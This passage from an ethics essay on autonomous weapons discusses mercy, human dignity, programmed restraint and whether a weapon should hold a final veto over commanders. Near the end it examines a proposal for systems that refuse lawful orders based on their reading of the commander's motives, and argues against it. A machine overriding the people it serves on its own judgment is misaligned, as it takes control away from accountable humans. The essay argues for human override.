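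The argument from dignity is harder to apply to modern war. Orwell held his fire because he saw a man holding up his trousers, but an artillery crew firing at map coordinates cannot see its targets. The crew can refuse to fire, but not for Orwell's reason. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that replace soldiers who can see the people they attack. Shany and Shereshevsky also think a soldier who follows an AI system's recommendation remains free because he can still refuse. But in drone simulations by Holbrook and colleagues, most people who disagreed with a robot gave way to it, so this freedom may preserve soldiers' dignity without saving many lives.

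### Whether restraint can be programmed

The most obvious reply to Shany and Shereshevsky is that engineers might build a weapon that sometimes holds its fire when it could lawfully attack. They concede that this would weaken their argument, but see few signs that states plan to do it. They also warn that a machine built to imitate soldiers could copy their fear and vengefulness along with their mercy.

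Instead of making a machine imitate soldiers, an engineer could forbid it to attack soldiers who are bathing, undressed or running away unarmed. This rule would have protected the man Orwell chose not to shoot, even in cases where a tired or frightened soldier would have shot him. He might reasonably prefer it to the chance of meeting someone like Orwell. However, an enemy who learned of the rule could send his messengers out half-dressed, and it would not cover reasons for mercy that the engineer never thought of. It would still address the worry about scale, if a government wanted to adopt it.

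The argument from choice still holds in this case, because the engineer would have fixed the outcome in advance. But suppose the weapon spares one lawful target in ten at random. Nobody can predict whether it will fire, and everyone it finds has some hope, yet hardly anyone would think this restores human dignity. So uncertainty alone can't be what matters. The better explanation is that Orwell recognised another person and let him go, which a random number generator cannot do.

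This explanation brings the argument back towards compassion, and Heller's reply about anger applies again. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that even a whim belongs to somebody, so it expresses human agency, which chance does not. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how many civilian lives such agency is worth. They allow that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh it. Until someone demonstrates such a reduction, having an operator who can watch and stop the attack would preserve the freedom they care about, even if the machine also refuses unlawful attacks.

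### The case against a final veto

A final veto goes further, because people can still spare a target but cannot insist on attacking one. Grimal and Pollard compare a refusing machine to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake. They acknowledge that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max in 2019. In two crashes that killed 346 people, faulty sensor readings had caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up. A weapon's veto only prevents an attack, so it is less dangerous in most situations. But if a false hospital listing protects a launcher that is shelling a town, the commander will be unable to stop the shelling unless he has another weapon.

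Commanders already have to plan for weapons that miss or fail to explode. A refusal on a few known grounds is easier to plan for than a random fault, so it need not destroy their authority. Grimal and Pollard would go much further and have the system reject even a lawful order if it detected that the commander had erred out of revenge or self-preservation. But an angry commander may still order an attack that is lawful and necessary, and a machine that blocked it because of his motives would be taking over his job. Grimal and Pollard also expect that the duty to take precautions will require commanders to use such systems and respect their refusals. The duty could well require a commander to consult software that identifies targets better than he can, but not necessarily to obey it when he has good evidence that it is wrong.

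Tampering is a more serious danger. An enemy who gained access to the list of protected sites could add its own headquarters and ammunition stores, and every weapon in the fleet would refuse to attack them. An override would let people work around the false entries, but the enemy might instead forge the override codes and make the weapons attack real hospitals. If an army can secure only the list or the override, it should secure the override. A fleet that cannot fire may lose a battle and leave civilians to suffer under the victor, but a fleet without constraints could kill thousands of them directly.

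Somebody also has to write the rules for refusal, and Grimal and Pollard expect states to program their own view of the duty to disobey into their machines. A German weapon might then refuse orders that an American one would carry out. Limiting the veto to a short list of acts that every state already forbids, such as attacking people who have surrendered, would avoid most of this disagreement. The law allows no exceptions for such acts, so a veto that worked perfectly would never block a lawful attack. A real one could still do so by mistake, for example if soldiers pretended to surrender and then opened fire.

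Even a final veto would bind only the people using the weapon, because the government that owns it could change the software between missions. Galliott and Scholz suggest making the ability to recognise protected objects a recommended standard in the legal reviews that the First Additional Protocol requires for new weapons. They also suggest that states share the code, which would make the feature cheaper and leave governments with fewer excuses for omitting it. But states conduct these reviews themselves, usually in private, and a government that intended to attack hospitals could remove the feature after the review.
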